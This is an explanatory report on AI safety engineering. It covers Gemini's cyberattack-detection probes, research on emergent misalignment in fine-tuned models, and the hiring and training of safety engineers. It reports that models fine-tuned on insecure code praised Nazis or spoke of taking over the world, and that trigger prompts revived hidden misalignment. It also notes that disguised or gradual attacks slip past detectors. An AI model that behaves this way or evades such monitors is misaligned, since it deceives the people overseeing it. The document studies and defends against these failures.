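The third project put a safeguard into a commercial product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble ordinary questions from programmers and security staff, so a detector can easily miss attacks or flag many innocent people.

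The simplest detector is a second language model that classifies every request as harmful or harmless. It is accurate but expensive, because it has to process the whole request again. If it is about as capable as the first model, it can double the cost of the service.

A probe avoids most of this by using activations that the first model has already computed. It is a very small network that turns them into a single score. Its first step might reduce 8,192 numbers per token to 100, which takes about 819,000 multiplications. A 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly 70 billion for the same token. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model does.

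The basic probe scores each token and averages the scores. This works on short requests, but Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and averaging over that many can hide an attack. Suppose harmful tokens score +8, ordinary ones score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. A 200-token request with 100 harmful tokens averages +3.5. A request with the same 100 tokens among 900,000 tokens of harmless code averages −0.999.

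Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this but causes false alarms on long requests. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the limit, a harmless request of 1,000 tokens sets off the alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages. This reduces the effect of a single odd token, while a short attack still stands out.

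| Detector | Ordinary short requests flagged | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe, simple average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe, average with learned weights | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Probe, highest score | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
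| Probe, highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Probe with learned weights, trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

In use, the probe in the third row would have missed nearly nine in ten long attacks. A team that tested only short requests would have found little wrong with it, because it wrongly flagged as few short requests as Flash did and missed only slightly more short attacks.

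### Paying with computing or with a better design

The last row of the table shows that ordinary training on long inputs also solves the problem. But at a width of 8,192, the activations for a single million-token input take up 16.4 gigabytes, so those for a thousand such inputs take up as much space as those for the billion tokens in the autoencoder example. The activations don't fit in the processors' memory, so the team had to write software that kept moving them in and out. Even after improvements that made the processors about five times as productive, training cost 22 times as much as it did on short inputs.

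The new design got most of the benefit with short training inputs alone. This saving helped Kramár and colleagues train each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points, which would have been very expensive at 22 times the cost. The runs showed that the choice of design had mattered far more than the random starting point. Using only one layer of the model also made so many runs practical, because they could save the activations to disk once and reuse them. They say that recomputing the activations each time makes more sense for a system that reads many layers, because storage grows with the number of layers.

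An infrastructure engineer working alone might well have built the data pipeline and accepted the resources it required. Without that engineering skill, a researcher couldn't have done the long-input run needed to tell how close the less demanding design came.

Two other decisions depended more on research judgment than on systems skill. The team made long test inputs by placing harmful requests inside large collections of code. They then removed 1,711 of the 2,147 inputs because these contained requests that also appeared in the training data, and a probe might have done well on them only by recognising those requests.

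The other decision was how to combine the different errors into one number. The team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all traffic is harmless. It had first used a ratio of fifty to one, under which a probe that missed 92% of long attacks scored better overall than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed 6%. Kramár and colleagues noticed the very high miss rates, changed the ratio, and published both sets of results. Readers need the older set too, because changing a measure after seeing the results can be a way to choose which method wins.

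### What the probe can and can't do

A false-alarm rate below 1% can still be too high. If 100 out of a million short requests were attacks, the selected probe would catch 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms at the rates in the table, so nearly 99% of its alarms would be wrong.

One remedy is to use the probe for the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that combining their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way produced a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap considerably, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

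The selected probe missed 26% of attacks in conversations that became harmful only gradually, and Flash missed 14%. When another model had rewritten the requests to disguise them, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. The probes examine only users' messages, not Gemini's replies. An attacker who keeps adjusting the request will probably get past either detector.

The work led to a safeguard that Google has put into versions of Gemini that the public uses. The paper credits the deployment to a separate group and names 15 people in it, none of whom is an author. That fits Rohin Shah's remark that connecting a model's internal workings to the software around it takes many teams.

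### Who did which part

Readers can't tell from most author lists whether one person had both skills. Kamath and colleagues mark two of their eleven authors as core research contributors, and Golechha and Black share equal credit for the replication, but neither note distinguishes building the system from designing the comparisons. Contribution statements, which record who did what, are more useful, and two of these projects published one.

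János Kramár is the clearest example. According to the statement in the Gemini paper, he built the project's foundational infrastructure and was the first to find that probes using the highest score could handle long inputs. The other six authors have narrower entries. For example, Zheng Wang ran the training on long inputs and led the comparison with language models, while Arthur Conmy proposed the project and ran nearly all the final evaluations.

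Templeton and colleagues give a much longer account of what their 26 authors did. Adly Templeton split the autoencoder across processors, and Tom Conerly helped scale up the collection of activations. Both also found and fixed machine-learning bugs and ran many of the experiments that improved the method. Conerly worked on the scaling experiments too, and persuaded the team to train a standard set of autoencoders at regular intervals. These runs served as an experimental control for new ideas and as a software test that revealed when a code change had accidentally made things worse.

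Leaving aside writing and diagrams, nine of the 26 are listed under both engineering (infrastructure, tools and core methods) and the analysis of results. Fewer than nine are hybrid engineers, because two are listed under engineering only for helping to tidy the code, and others built displays for looking at features, which is useful but not large-scale infrastructure.

The same statement also has good examples of specialists working together. Jonathan Marcus, who wrote the shuffle with help from Conerly, isn't credited with analysing the resulting features. Andy Jones built the software for recording activations and inserting altered ones, which other people used for their experiments. According to Strad's summary of the team's discussion, the researchers said that breadth was often more valuable to them than deep skill in one area, but also that their engineers and scientists worked closely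 together, which would reduce the need for any one person to be broad.

A contribution statement records what people did, not how well they could have done it or whether someone else was available. Kramár may have built the infrastructure because he was the best person to do it, or because he needed it first. The statement also can't show that two specialists would have missed the finding about long inputs.

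The projects that become public are also a biased sample. A company has little reason to describe an interpretability project it abandoned because nobody could get the shuffle to work, and some of these accounts double as recruitment, such as Goodfire's, which ends by inviting engineers and researchers to apply for jobs. The bias isn't total, since Templeton and colleagues reported the penalty that failed and the UK AI Security Institute published a replication that only partly succeeded.

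Accounts of successful projects alone could mislead readers even if every account were accurate. Suppose a company runs 50 projects, 40 with a hybrid engineer and 10 with a pair of specialists, and half of each kind succeed. If the company publishes only the 25 successes, readers will find that 20 of them, or 80%, had a hybrid engineer, although projects with one were no more likely to succeed. To compare the success rates, readers would also need to know who worked on the 25 failures.

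## Safety research done without such engineers

Good research that required no infrastructure skill is a more direct test of the claim that safety work needs both skills. The best-known example is *Emergent Misalignment*, the paper that named the effect. Jan Betley and colleagues published it in February 2025, nine months before Anthropic's study of cheating in its own training environments.

### A discovery made through a fine-tuning service

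Betley and colleagues started with 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They trained GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, with one pass through these examples in batches of four, for a total of 1,500 updates. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or talked of taking over the world.

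How often it did so depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions the original team picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions it had chosen in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a model trained on secure code.

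The original team fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, without access to the model's parameters. The customer uploads a file of examples and chooses a few settings, then queries the model after OpenAI has trained it on its own machines, so nobody on the team had to split a model across processors or restart a crashed run.

The difficult part was the research design. The team trained a second model on secure answers, and it stayed aligned, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause the effect. Another model, trained on data in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, also seemed to stay aligned. This suggested that the bad intent implied by the first dataset mattered more than the flawed code.

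### Follow-up work, inside and outside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers continued the work with resources that no customer had. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training and trained a sparse autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's pre-training data. Among the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, they found one for a "toxic persona", and they could raise or lower misalignment by changing its strength. They also reported that training the misaligned model on about 200 good examples completely suppressed the misalignment on their tests.

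*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested cures of this kind by giving models up to 10,000 good examples after the insecure code. The models then passed the usual questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their earlier training, for example by asking for the reply as a Python string. Mixing good and bad data had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when the prompt asked for a Python string. Any paying customer could have run this test, but they would first have had to suspect that the usual questions were missing something.

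In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and more risky advice then failed to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model a second time. A model of this size takes up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on one H100. More infrastructure skill would hardly have helped, because the result depended on someone noticing the difference in length.

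Larger comparisons have made the effect look less uniform. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code. Only two became misaligned in both of their runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had almost finished learning to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. When they trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, and too early in training for early stopping to work as well.

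In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ greatly in which kinds had increased, so two groups that both report 10% may have found different problems. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so it is hard to know how much of the difference would recur in a second run.

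These groups disagree about how common and how lasting emergent misalignment is, and most of the disagreement is about controls, test questions and scoring. Progress in this line of work has been limited more by research judgment than by infrastructure.

That could change for closed models, because OpenAI is withdrawing the fine-tuning service that made the original study possible. On 7 May 2026, it closed the service to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it stopped new training by those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The last date on its schedule is 6 January 2027. Outside researchers may soon be unable to test new ideas about GPT-4o, however good their engineering.

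### Managed training for open models

Other services let researchers train open models. With Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the user writes the training loop as a Python script on a computer that needs no GPU, and the company carries out each step on its own processors. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December 2025 that the service had become generally available. Its basic operations are:

- `sample`, which generates text from the current model
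- `forward_backward`, which takes the user's data and loss function and computes the gradients
- `optim_step`, which uses the gradients to change the model
- `save_state`, which stores the model's current state.

For the experiment on flawed rewards, the script would call `sample` to get eight attempts at each coding problem. It would run the flawed tests in the team's own sandbox and turn the scores into advantages. Then it would send the attempts and their advantages to `forward_backward`, call `optim_step` and repeat. Every 50 steps it could save a copy of the model for the dishonesty tests. The team could try a larger model by changing one string in the script.

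Tinker supports only LoRA. The parameters that LoRA adds form two thin tables for each large table of numbers in the model, and the software adds their product to the original. With a common width of 32, the saving is:

original table = 8,192 × 8,192 = 67.1 million numbers

two thin tables = 32 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 0.52 million numbers, or 0.8%

If the added parameters come to 1% of a 70-billion-parameter model, they need 11 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. The fixed model needs 140, so the total is 151 gigabytes instead of 1,120. LoRA also lets Thinking Machines share processors among several customers' runs, which lowers the cost.

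Tinker therefore divides the model, schedules runs and recovers from hardware failures, which a hybrid engineer would otherwise do. The user still has to build the sandbox, choose the loss and decide whether to drop long rollouts. Tinker also doesn't let users train all the parameters, which the invented team wanted to do. Users can add a statistical correction for training-inference mismatch to the loss, but only the company can change the arithmetic that causes the mismatch.

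A managed service also doesn't guarantee good settings. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) used Tinker to train Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. This would once have been a serious engineering project for two university researchers. On a 100-point scale, the larger model's alignment fell from 88.8 to 53.5 after training on insecure code, but only to 83.5 after training on secure code.

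The same recipe failed on DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered most questions with code after either kind of training. Costa and Vicente could score only 18 of 240 answers from the insecure version, so they left DeepSeek out of their results. Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same model on insecure code and got the strongest misalignment in their study. They used batches of 128, which meant 43 updates, compared with about 1,500 for batches of four. The two teams also used different test questions, so the number of updates may not be the full explanation. But anyone who had tried only the first recipe might have concluded that training on insecure code makes this model answer with code and doesn't misalign it.

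Thinking Machines acknowledged at the launch that good results require "getting many details right" and published a library of worked methods to help. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, was among the first users and ran RL on a 32-billion-parameter model. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open models and lists emergent misalignment among the topics the company would like to fund.

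### Tools that other people have built

Interpretability needs more than a training service, because somebody has to train the autoencoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a free set of autoencoders for every layer of five of Google's open Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The first Gemma Scope stored about a fifth as much data. Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that it used about 15% of the compute needed to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

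A user pays almost none of this. If a model's activations are 5,000 numbers wide, an autoencoder with 16,000 features has:

2 × 5,000 × 16,000 = 160 million parameters, or 0.32 gigabytes at 16 bits each

A small Gemma 3 model fits on a laptop, and even the largest fits on one H100. Transcoders are already available for every layer, so a researcher can use them with Anthropic's free circuit-tracing library to trace circuits without training anything.

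Users have to accept the makers' choices. The widest autoencoders, with a million features, cover only four layers of each model. Cross-layer transcoders, whose size grows with the square of the number of layers, exist only for the two smallest models. An autoencoder trained on the original model may also miss concepts the model learns during later fine-tuning. This is not always a serious problem, since OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona feature with an autoencoder they had trained before the fine-tuning.

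Model size is a more awkward limit for studying emergent misalignment with Gemma Scope 2. Training on insecure code consistently misaligned only models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the tools only cover models with up to 27 billion. But training on reckless medical advice misaligned even the 4-billion-parameter model that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. A researcher who knows this can train on medical advice instead and use the free tools, which takes research judgment and saves a great deal of engineering.

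A narrow question can also make the engineering smaller. Costa and Vicente wanted to know whether insecure code made a model's internal representations of different characters more alike. They gave the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 short role-play prompts and saved one activation from each of its 94 layers:

1,000 × 94 × 4,096 = 385 million numbers, or less than a gigabyte at 16 bits each

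In the final layer, the representations varied along about 10% fewer effective dimensions than before. After training on secure code, the drop was less than half as large. The researchers still had to run a model that needs at least six H100s, but they didn't have to shuffle petabytes of data, as Anthropic did for Sonnet.

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a platform for evaluations, in May 2024. OECD's catalogue entry, *Inspect*, lists reusable components for building tests and a viewer that runs in a web browser. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, the aim was to let a wider range of groups develop evaluations. With Inspect, a team doesn't have to write its own software to run and record tests, but it still has to choose scenarios and check the judge. The institute has since published its working methods too (*Releasing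 AISI’s Engineering Playbook*), probably because people couldn't learn from the software alone how to evaluate frontier models at scale.

All these tools still depend on a few people with infrastructure skill, but any number of researchers can use them. *Gemma Scope 2*, for example, has six authors. The field therefore needs fewer hybrid engineers than it would if every group built its own tools, as long as someone keeps building new tools as models change.

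### A researcher paired with an engineer

An organisation can also pair a researcher with an engineer. MATS found that frontier companies already treat research and production implementation as distinct jobs. Such a pair works best when each person can use the other's work without knowing how it was done, as when a researcher asks for the activations from one layer on a given set of texts. The Gemini team, for instance, could train new probes on its saved activations without changing the software that collected them. When the methods are known and requests seldom change, one engineer can serve several researchers.

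The arrangement works less well when researchers don't yet know what to ask for. Schreiber and Goldstein wanted to find the point in training at which GPT-4o became misaligned, but OpenAI's service returned only the finished model. They tried training on small slices of the data in turn, but very small slices produced no measurable change and larger ones skipped the point they were looking for. They then lowered the learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task, but they still couldn't tell when the misalignment had begun.

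An engineer in the same office could have saved the model every few steps as soon as the researchers asked. But an engineer is less help when researchers don't know there is a problem to ask about, as with the filter that silently discarded long, honest attempts.

Waiting is the other weakness. Suppose an experiment takes one day, and some experiments first need a change to the infrastructure. A hybrid engineer makes the change in a day. A specialist is faster and needs half a day, but may be busy with other work. The average time is:

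days per experiment = 1 + share that need a change × (days of waiting + days of work)

Over 60 working days, the approximate number of experiments would be:

| Experiments that need a change | Hybrid engineer | Specialist available at once | Specialist after a three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 57 | 59 | 51 |
| 1 in 5 | 50 | 55 | 35 |
| All | 30 | 40 | 13 |

With these numbers, a pair does better than a hybrid engineer whenever the specialist is free. A three-day wait reduces output only slightly if changes are rare, but by more than half if every experiment needs a change. In practice, the loss would be smaller because the researcher could run something else while waiting, though that isn't always possible for someone who uses each result to choose the next experiment.

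A manager can remove much of the delay by assigning an engineer to one research team full time. That may be easier than finding a hybrid engineer, though it is expensive if the team needs changes only once a month.

### Where access matters more than skill

None of these substitutes lets an outsider access a company's unreleased models or production training data, or change the model that customers use. Tinker trains only open models, and Gemma Scope 2 covers only Gemma. An outsider using Inspect can test a commercial model only through the access the company allows.

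Dubiński and colleagues reached this limit when they studied inoculation prompting. Developers using this method tell the model during training that a bad behaviour, such as cheating on tests, is acceptable in that setting, so that the model is less likely to learn to behave badly in general. Anthropic has used it in production RL. Dubiński and colleagues tested it in ordinary fine-tuning and found that it prevented misalignment on the usual questions, but that prompts resembling the training instruction could still trigger misalignment, even when they meant the opposite.

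To get closer to Anthropic's conditions, they trained one model on its own answers and another on examples that included reasoning. Each change generally reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it. They could not repeat Anthropic's RL. To find out whether the method left such triggers in Claude, someone would need Anthropic's training environments and a second version of the model trained without the instruction.

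Anthropic could run that comparison, and only Google can install a probe in Gemini, but a company can give the necessary access to a researcher and an engineer who work together. The need for access therefore doesn't show that one person must have both skills.

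## Why these engineers are hard to hire and to train

A company may prefer to hire one person with both skills, even if two people could share the work. That person could be hard to find for at least five reasons: few people may be good at both, research judgment may take years to develop, interviews may fail to detect it, teams that make models more capable may want to hire the same people, and training programmes may leave out part of the job. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

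### How rare the combination is

Suppose one candidate in ten is good enough at infrastructure and one in ten has good enough research judgment. If the skills are independent, so that having one doesn't change the chance of having the other, then:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one candidate in a hundred

MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 fellowship. In a pool of that size, 22 people would have both skills.

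The skills are probably not independent, though. General ability helps with both, and so does time spent running experiments on large models. Suppose each skill follows a bell curve and the correlation between them is 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. A candidate in the top tenth for one skill then has about a 32% chance of being in the top tenth for the other:

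0.1 × 0.32 = 0.032, or about one candidate in 31

The same pool would now contain about 70 such people. But the correlation could also be negative, because debugging clusters leaves less time for designing experiments. At −0.5, the pool would contain one or two.

Good evidence about the correlation between infrastructure skill and research judgment is hard to find. The closest is MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, which analyses a written exercise in which 393 applicants assessed an invented research direction. Their results had a correlation of only 0.03 with the composite score MATS had given their applications. This is weak evidence that the two skills are independent, because research skills made up half of the composite and technical skills only 35%, so the low correlation may mean that two measures of research ability disagree. MATS had also already rejected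 most applicants with low composite scores, which tends to weaken any correlation with that score.

### Slow feedback

People develop research judgment largely by predicting results and finding out whether they were right. The length of an experiment limits how often they can do this:

365 days ÷ 3 days = about 120 experiments a year

52 weeks ÷ 6 weeks = 8 complete runs a year

After only eight experiments, a person has learned little from the results, and colleagues can't tell much about that person's judgment. Suppose a good researcher correctly predicts which of two outcomes will happen 70% of the time, and someone who guesses is right 50% of the time. Over eight experiments, the guesser has a 14% chance of getting at least six right, and the good researcher has a 19% chance of getting four or fewer right. Over 120 experiments, the good researcher would get about 84 right, and the guesser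 would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing as well.

The real difference is smaller, because a long run produces many measurements and people also learn from their colleagues' experiments. People who work where many large runs are under way, usually at a frontier company, therefore have an advantage.

Engineers can practise faster on small models, and some of what they learn should transfer. Running a baseline, repeating each condition and reading the transcripts are useful habits at any size, but predictions transfer less reliably. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, someone who had practised only on small models would have wrongly expected the largest ones to stay aligned after training on insecure code, but would have been right about reckless medical advice.

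Systems skill probably transfers from small runs to large ones less well than research judgment does, because working with a gigabyte of activations doesn't teach an engineer how hard it is to shuffle a petabyte. A company could measure how well judgment transfers by asking researchers to write down their forecasts of the results before small and large runs, then checking whether the same people did well at both.

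### What tests and interviews can detect

Coding is easier to test than judgment, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. MATS used a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal and later compared applicants' scores with the ratings that mentors gave them during the fellowship. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports the results for three cohorts:

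| Cohort | Chance that an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one | Correlation of test score with mentor rating |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 71% | −0.11 (57 fellows) |
| 8.0 | 70% | −0.18 (70 fellows) |
| 9.0 | 78% | +0.02 (71 fellows) |

Chance alone would give 50% in the middle column, so the test helped predict who got in but not who did well afterwards. Coding ability may still matter, because only admitted fellows have ratings, and an applicant who got in despite a poor test probably had some other strength that made up for it. The test also covers general programming, not distributed training. Still, it did not help MATS choose among people good enough to be admitted, and MATS (2026) advised dropping it or giving it less weight.

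Other parts of the application did only somewhat better. Together, they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that an application can identify people unlikely to succeed, but that precise ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

The research-taste exercise was meant to test judgment directly. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants who got its highest grade as people they might take, compared with 12% of those who got the lowest. But the 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the 64.4 average for applicants with the highest grade. A take-home test of judgment may therefore measure the judgment of the applicant's AI model. Mentors also ranked applicants before working with them, so the exercise may predict mentors'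 first impressions better than it predicts how well applicants do research.

Mentors didn't seem to be looking for hybrid engineers. In MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, a statistical model of which applicants mentors ranked gave 57% of the weight to research skills and none to machine-learning engineering. The zero weight may reflect engineering's overlap with the separate scores for software and mathematics. Still, unusual infrastructure skill would have helped an applicant little at this stage.

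Watching people work should reveal more, but it takes time. Employers told MATS that three-month fellowships are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. If each run takes six weeks, a fellow would see two results in three months, and the mentor may have suggested both experiments.

### Competition for the same people

Someone who can run reinforcement learning at scale and judge the results is just as useful to a team that makes models more capable as to a safety team. Anthropic's fellowship has separate streams for safety, security, reinforcement learning, and machine-learning systems and performance, but Anthropic considers applicants for all of them by default because it expects the skills to overlap. Safety and capabilities applicants have been using the same portal, though Anthropic is working to separate them.

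Pay makes it hard for some safety employers to compete. The table below draws on Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* and the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026), and on the pay range of most UK AI Security Institute offers. METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

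| Employer | Place | Advertised annual pay in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco | $350,000–500,000 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | $174,000–253,000, plus a 15% target bonus and equity |
| METR | Berkeley | $250,000–450,000, or more for very experienced researchers |
| AI Security Institute | United Kingdom | £65,000–145,000, plus pension |
| Alan Turing Institute | London | £45,505–51,241 |

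Even with the full target bonus, the top of Google DeepMind's range is about $291,000, below the bottom of Anthropic's. But equity could close much of that gap, and Google DeepMind asks for only three years of experience in its advertisement, so the job may be more junior. METR, a non-profit, comes close to a frontier company on salary and describes its base pay as competitive with the top AI labs, but it can't offer shares that might multiply in value.

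Public employers are further behind on pay, even allowing for lower salaries in Britain generally. AISI's *Research Engineer* lists a package at one level that starts at £85,000, of which £42,495 is base salary and the rest is a technical allowance. That is still far less than the American companies offer.

The sums are far larger for a few leading researchers. According to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus at least $20 million in equity, to stop people from joining a rival start-up. Google DeepMind reportedly held some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months while paying their normal salaries.

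The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers. They give the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic had kept 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. SignalFire's researchers thought some of this was unsurprising, since Anthropic was a fashionable new company and Google DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff who could leave.

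*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) has more recent data on hires and departures than SignalFire, whose 2026 report has no new retention figures for individual AI companies. The data company Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic.

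These ratios depend as much on how fast a company is growing as on how likely its staff are to leave. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 such employees and each lose 50 in a year. If one hires 1,100 people and the other hires 100, their ratios are 22 and 2, although their staff are equally likely to leave. Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year, compared with 27% at Google DeepMind.

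Neither SignalFire nor Zeki separates safety staff from other staff. The field loses safety engineers only when they leave safety work. An engineer who moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic's alignment team fills a vacancy there but leaves one at Google DeepMind, which is a serious problem for that company.

### What the training programmes teach

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week course in London. In May and June 2026, it covered neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations and final projects, with a week for each. There were 571 applications, and 26 people finished. Their average self-rated confidence that they could build an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, rose from 2.9 to 7.6 out of ten. ARENA did not report testing whether they could build one.

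The course's published list of topics doesn't mention training across many processors, and a member of staff looked after the computing infrastructure. Some participants also wanted clearer guidance on what makes a strong evaluation, including baselines and statistical significance, which are matters of research judgment. Six participants had confirmed jobs in AI safety by the end, but all had received their offers before the course began. Two others had entered hiring processes because of the course.

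MATS offers more practice in research. Its fellows spend ten weeks on a project with a mentor, and its largest track is for people who are comfortable running models "at moderate scale" and have enough taste to know which experiments are worthwhile. Mentors often propose the project. Arthur Conmy, who proposed the work on probes for Gemini, tells applicants that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work quickly from scratch. That is a sensible use of ten weeks, but fellows may get less practice in choosing a problem than in working on it.

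When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 123 replied, and at least half of those from each cohort reported working at an AI safety organisation. Of the respondents, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Even so, the programme seems to help partly by showing employers who is good, which makes hiring easier but doesn't add to anyone's skill.

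The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, over 65% have published work from it, and over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full time. These are strong results, but a company that selects people carefully might have hired many of them anyway. Fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces instead of Anthropic's internal systems. The systems and performance stream comes closest to training hybrid engineers. Possible projects include building computing infrastructure for other fellows and a simulator for AI processors, and the stream is meant for people who can balance exploration with reliability.

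The budgets allow a little large-scale work. MATS gives fellows $8,000 a month for computing, and Anthropic about $15,000. The invented team needed at least 14 H100s to train all the parameters of its model, so it would probably rent two machines with eight each. At an assumed $2.50 per processor-hour:

16 processors × 24 hours × $2.50 = $960 a day

The MATS budget would pay for about eight days a month on two rented machines, and Anthropic's for about fifteen. Either could cover one short run, but hardly a baseline and several repetitions of each. Renting two machines also wouldn't teach anyone to work in a codebase that hundreds of other people are changing.

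### The remedies that employers proposed

The employers who spoke to MATS suggested giving fellows a shared cluster and a large model codebase, where they would submit changes for review and deal with problems caused by other people's changes. This would address the largest gap in the programmes. A company is unlikely to open its training code to outsiders, but fellows could get some of the same experience by contributing to large open projects such as SGLang, the program Goodfire modified.

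Another suggestion was to observe candidates for longer. This would help assess judgment more than anything else on the list, because more of their predictions would have time to prove right or wrong. It would also take more time from senior researchers, who are already scarce.

Some employers instead wanted a four-week trial used only for hiring, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates. Four weeks is enough for about nine three-day experiments, so employers could see how fast someone works and how they respond to a surprising result, but not whether they would choose a good project. The employers accepted that the trial would produce less research.

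Employers also proposed a structured evaluation from each fellow's mentor, with separate marks for research taste, speed, communication and independence. They trust assessments from known safety researchers more than those from professors, who tend to praise all their students highly. But MATS has already asked mentors to rate fellows on four dimensions, and a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation in the marks. Employers would learn more about whether a fellow is strong in both skills or just well liked from specific events, such as a run the fellow proposed to stop or a bug they traced through the training software.

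### Two routes into the job

A systems engineer can start contributing before learning much about research. BlueDot suggests making a single-GPU experiment run on many GPUs, or making overnight evaluations recover from failures. It also recommends repeating a published study with one variable changed, so that the engineer can predict the result and compare it with the published one. BlueDot thinks engineers can usually get the context they need by asking researchers good questions, but that leading a research direction takes far more expertise in machine learning.

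Employers do hire people at the start of this route. In one advertisement for systems work, Anthropic seeks engineers who want to learn more about machine-learning research, and lists experience with large machine-learning systems as optional. For its *Systems Security* track, MATS asks for real depth in systems or security and lists machine-learning expertise only as a preference. Some of Anthropic's first engineers also spent weeks at a time on research.

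Researchers usually need a job before they can learn to work on large systems, because those systems are inside companies. Two alumni who answered a 2024 MATS survey had gone on to work at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Their moves show that people can go from a safety fellowship to work on very large systems, but one described the job only as pretraining, so safety research may have lost a person. This route should have more candidates in future. Twelve of ARENA's 26 participants in 2026 had a doctorate or were studying for one, and only four had worked as professional software engineers for more than a year. Earlier cohorts had more mid-career engineers.

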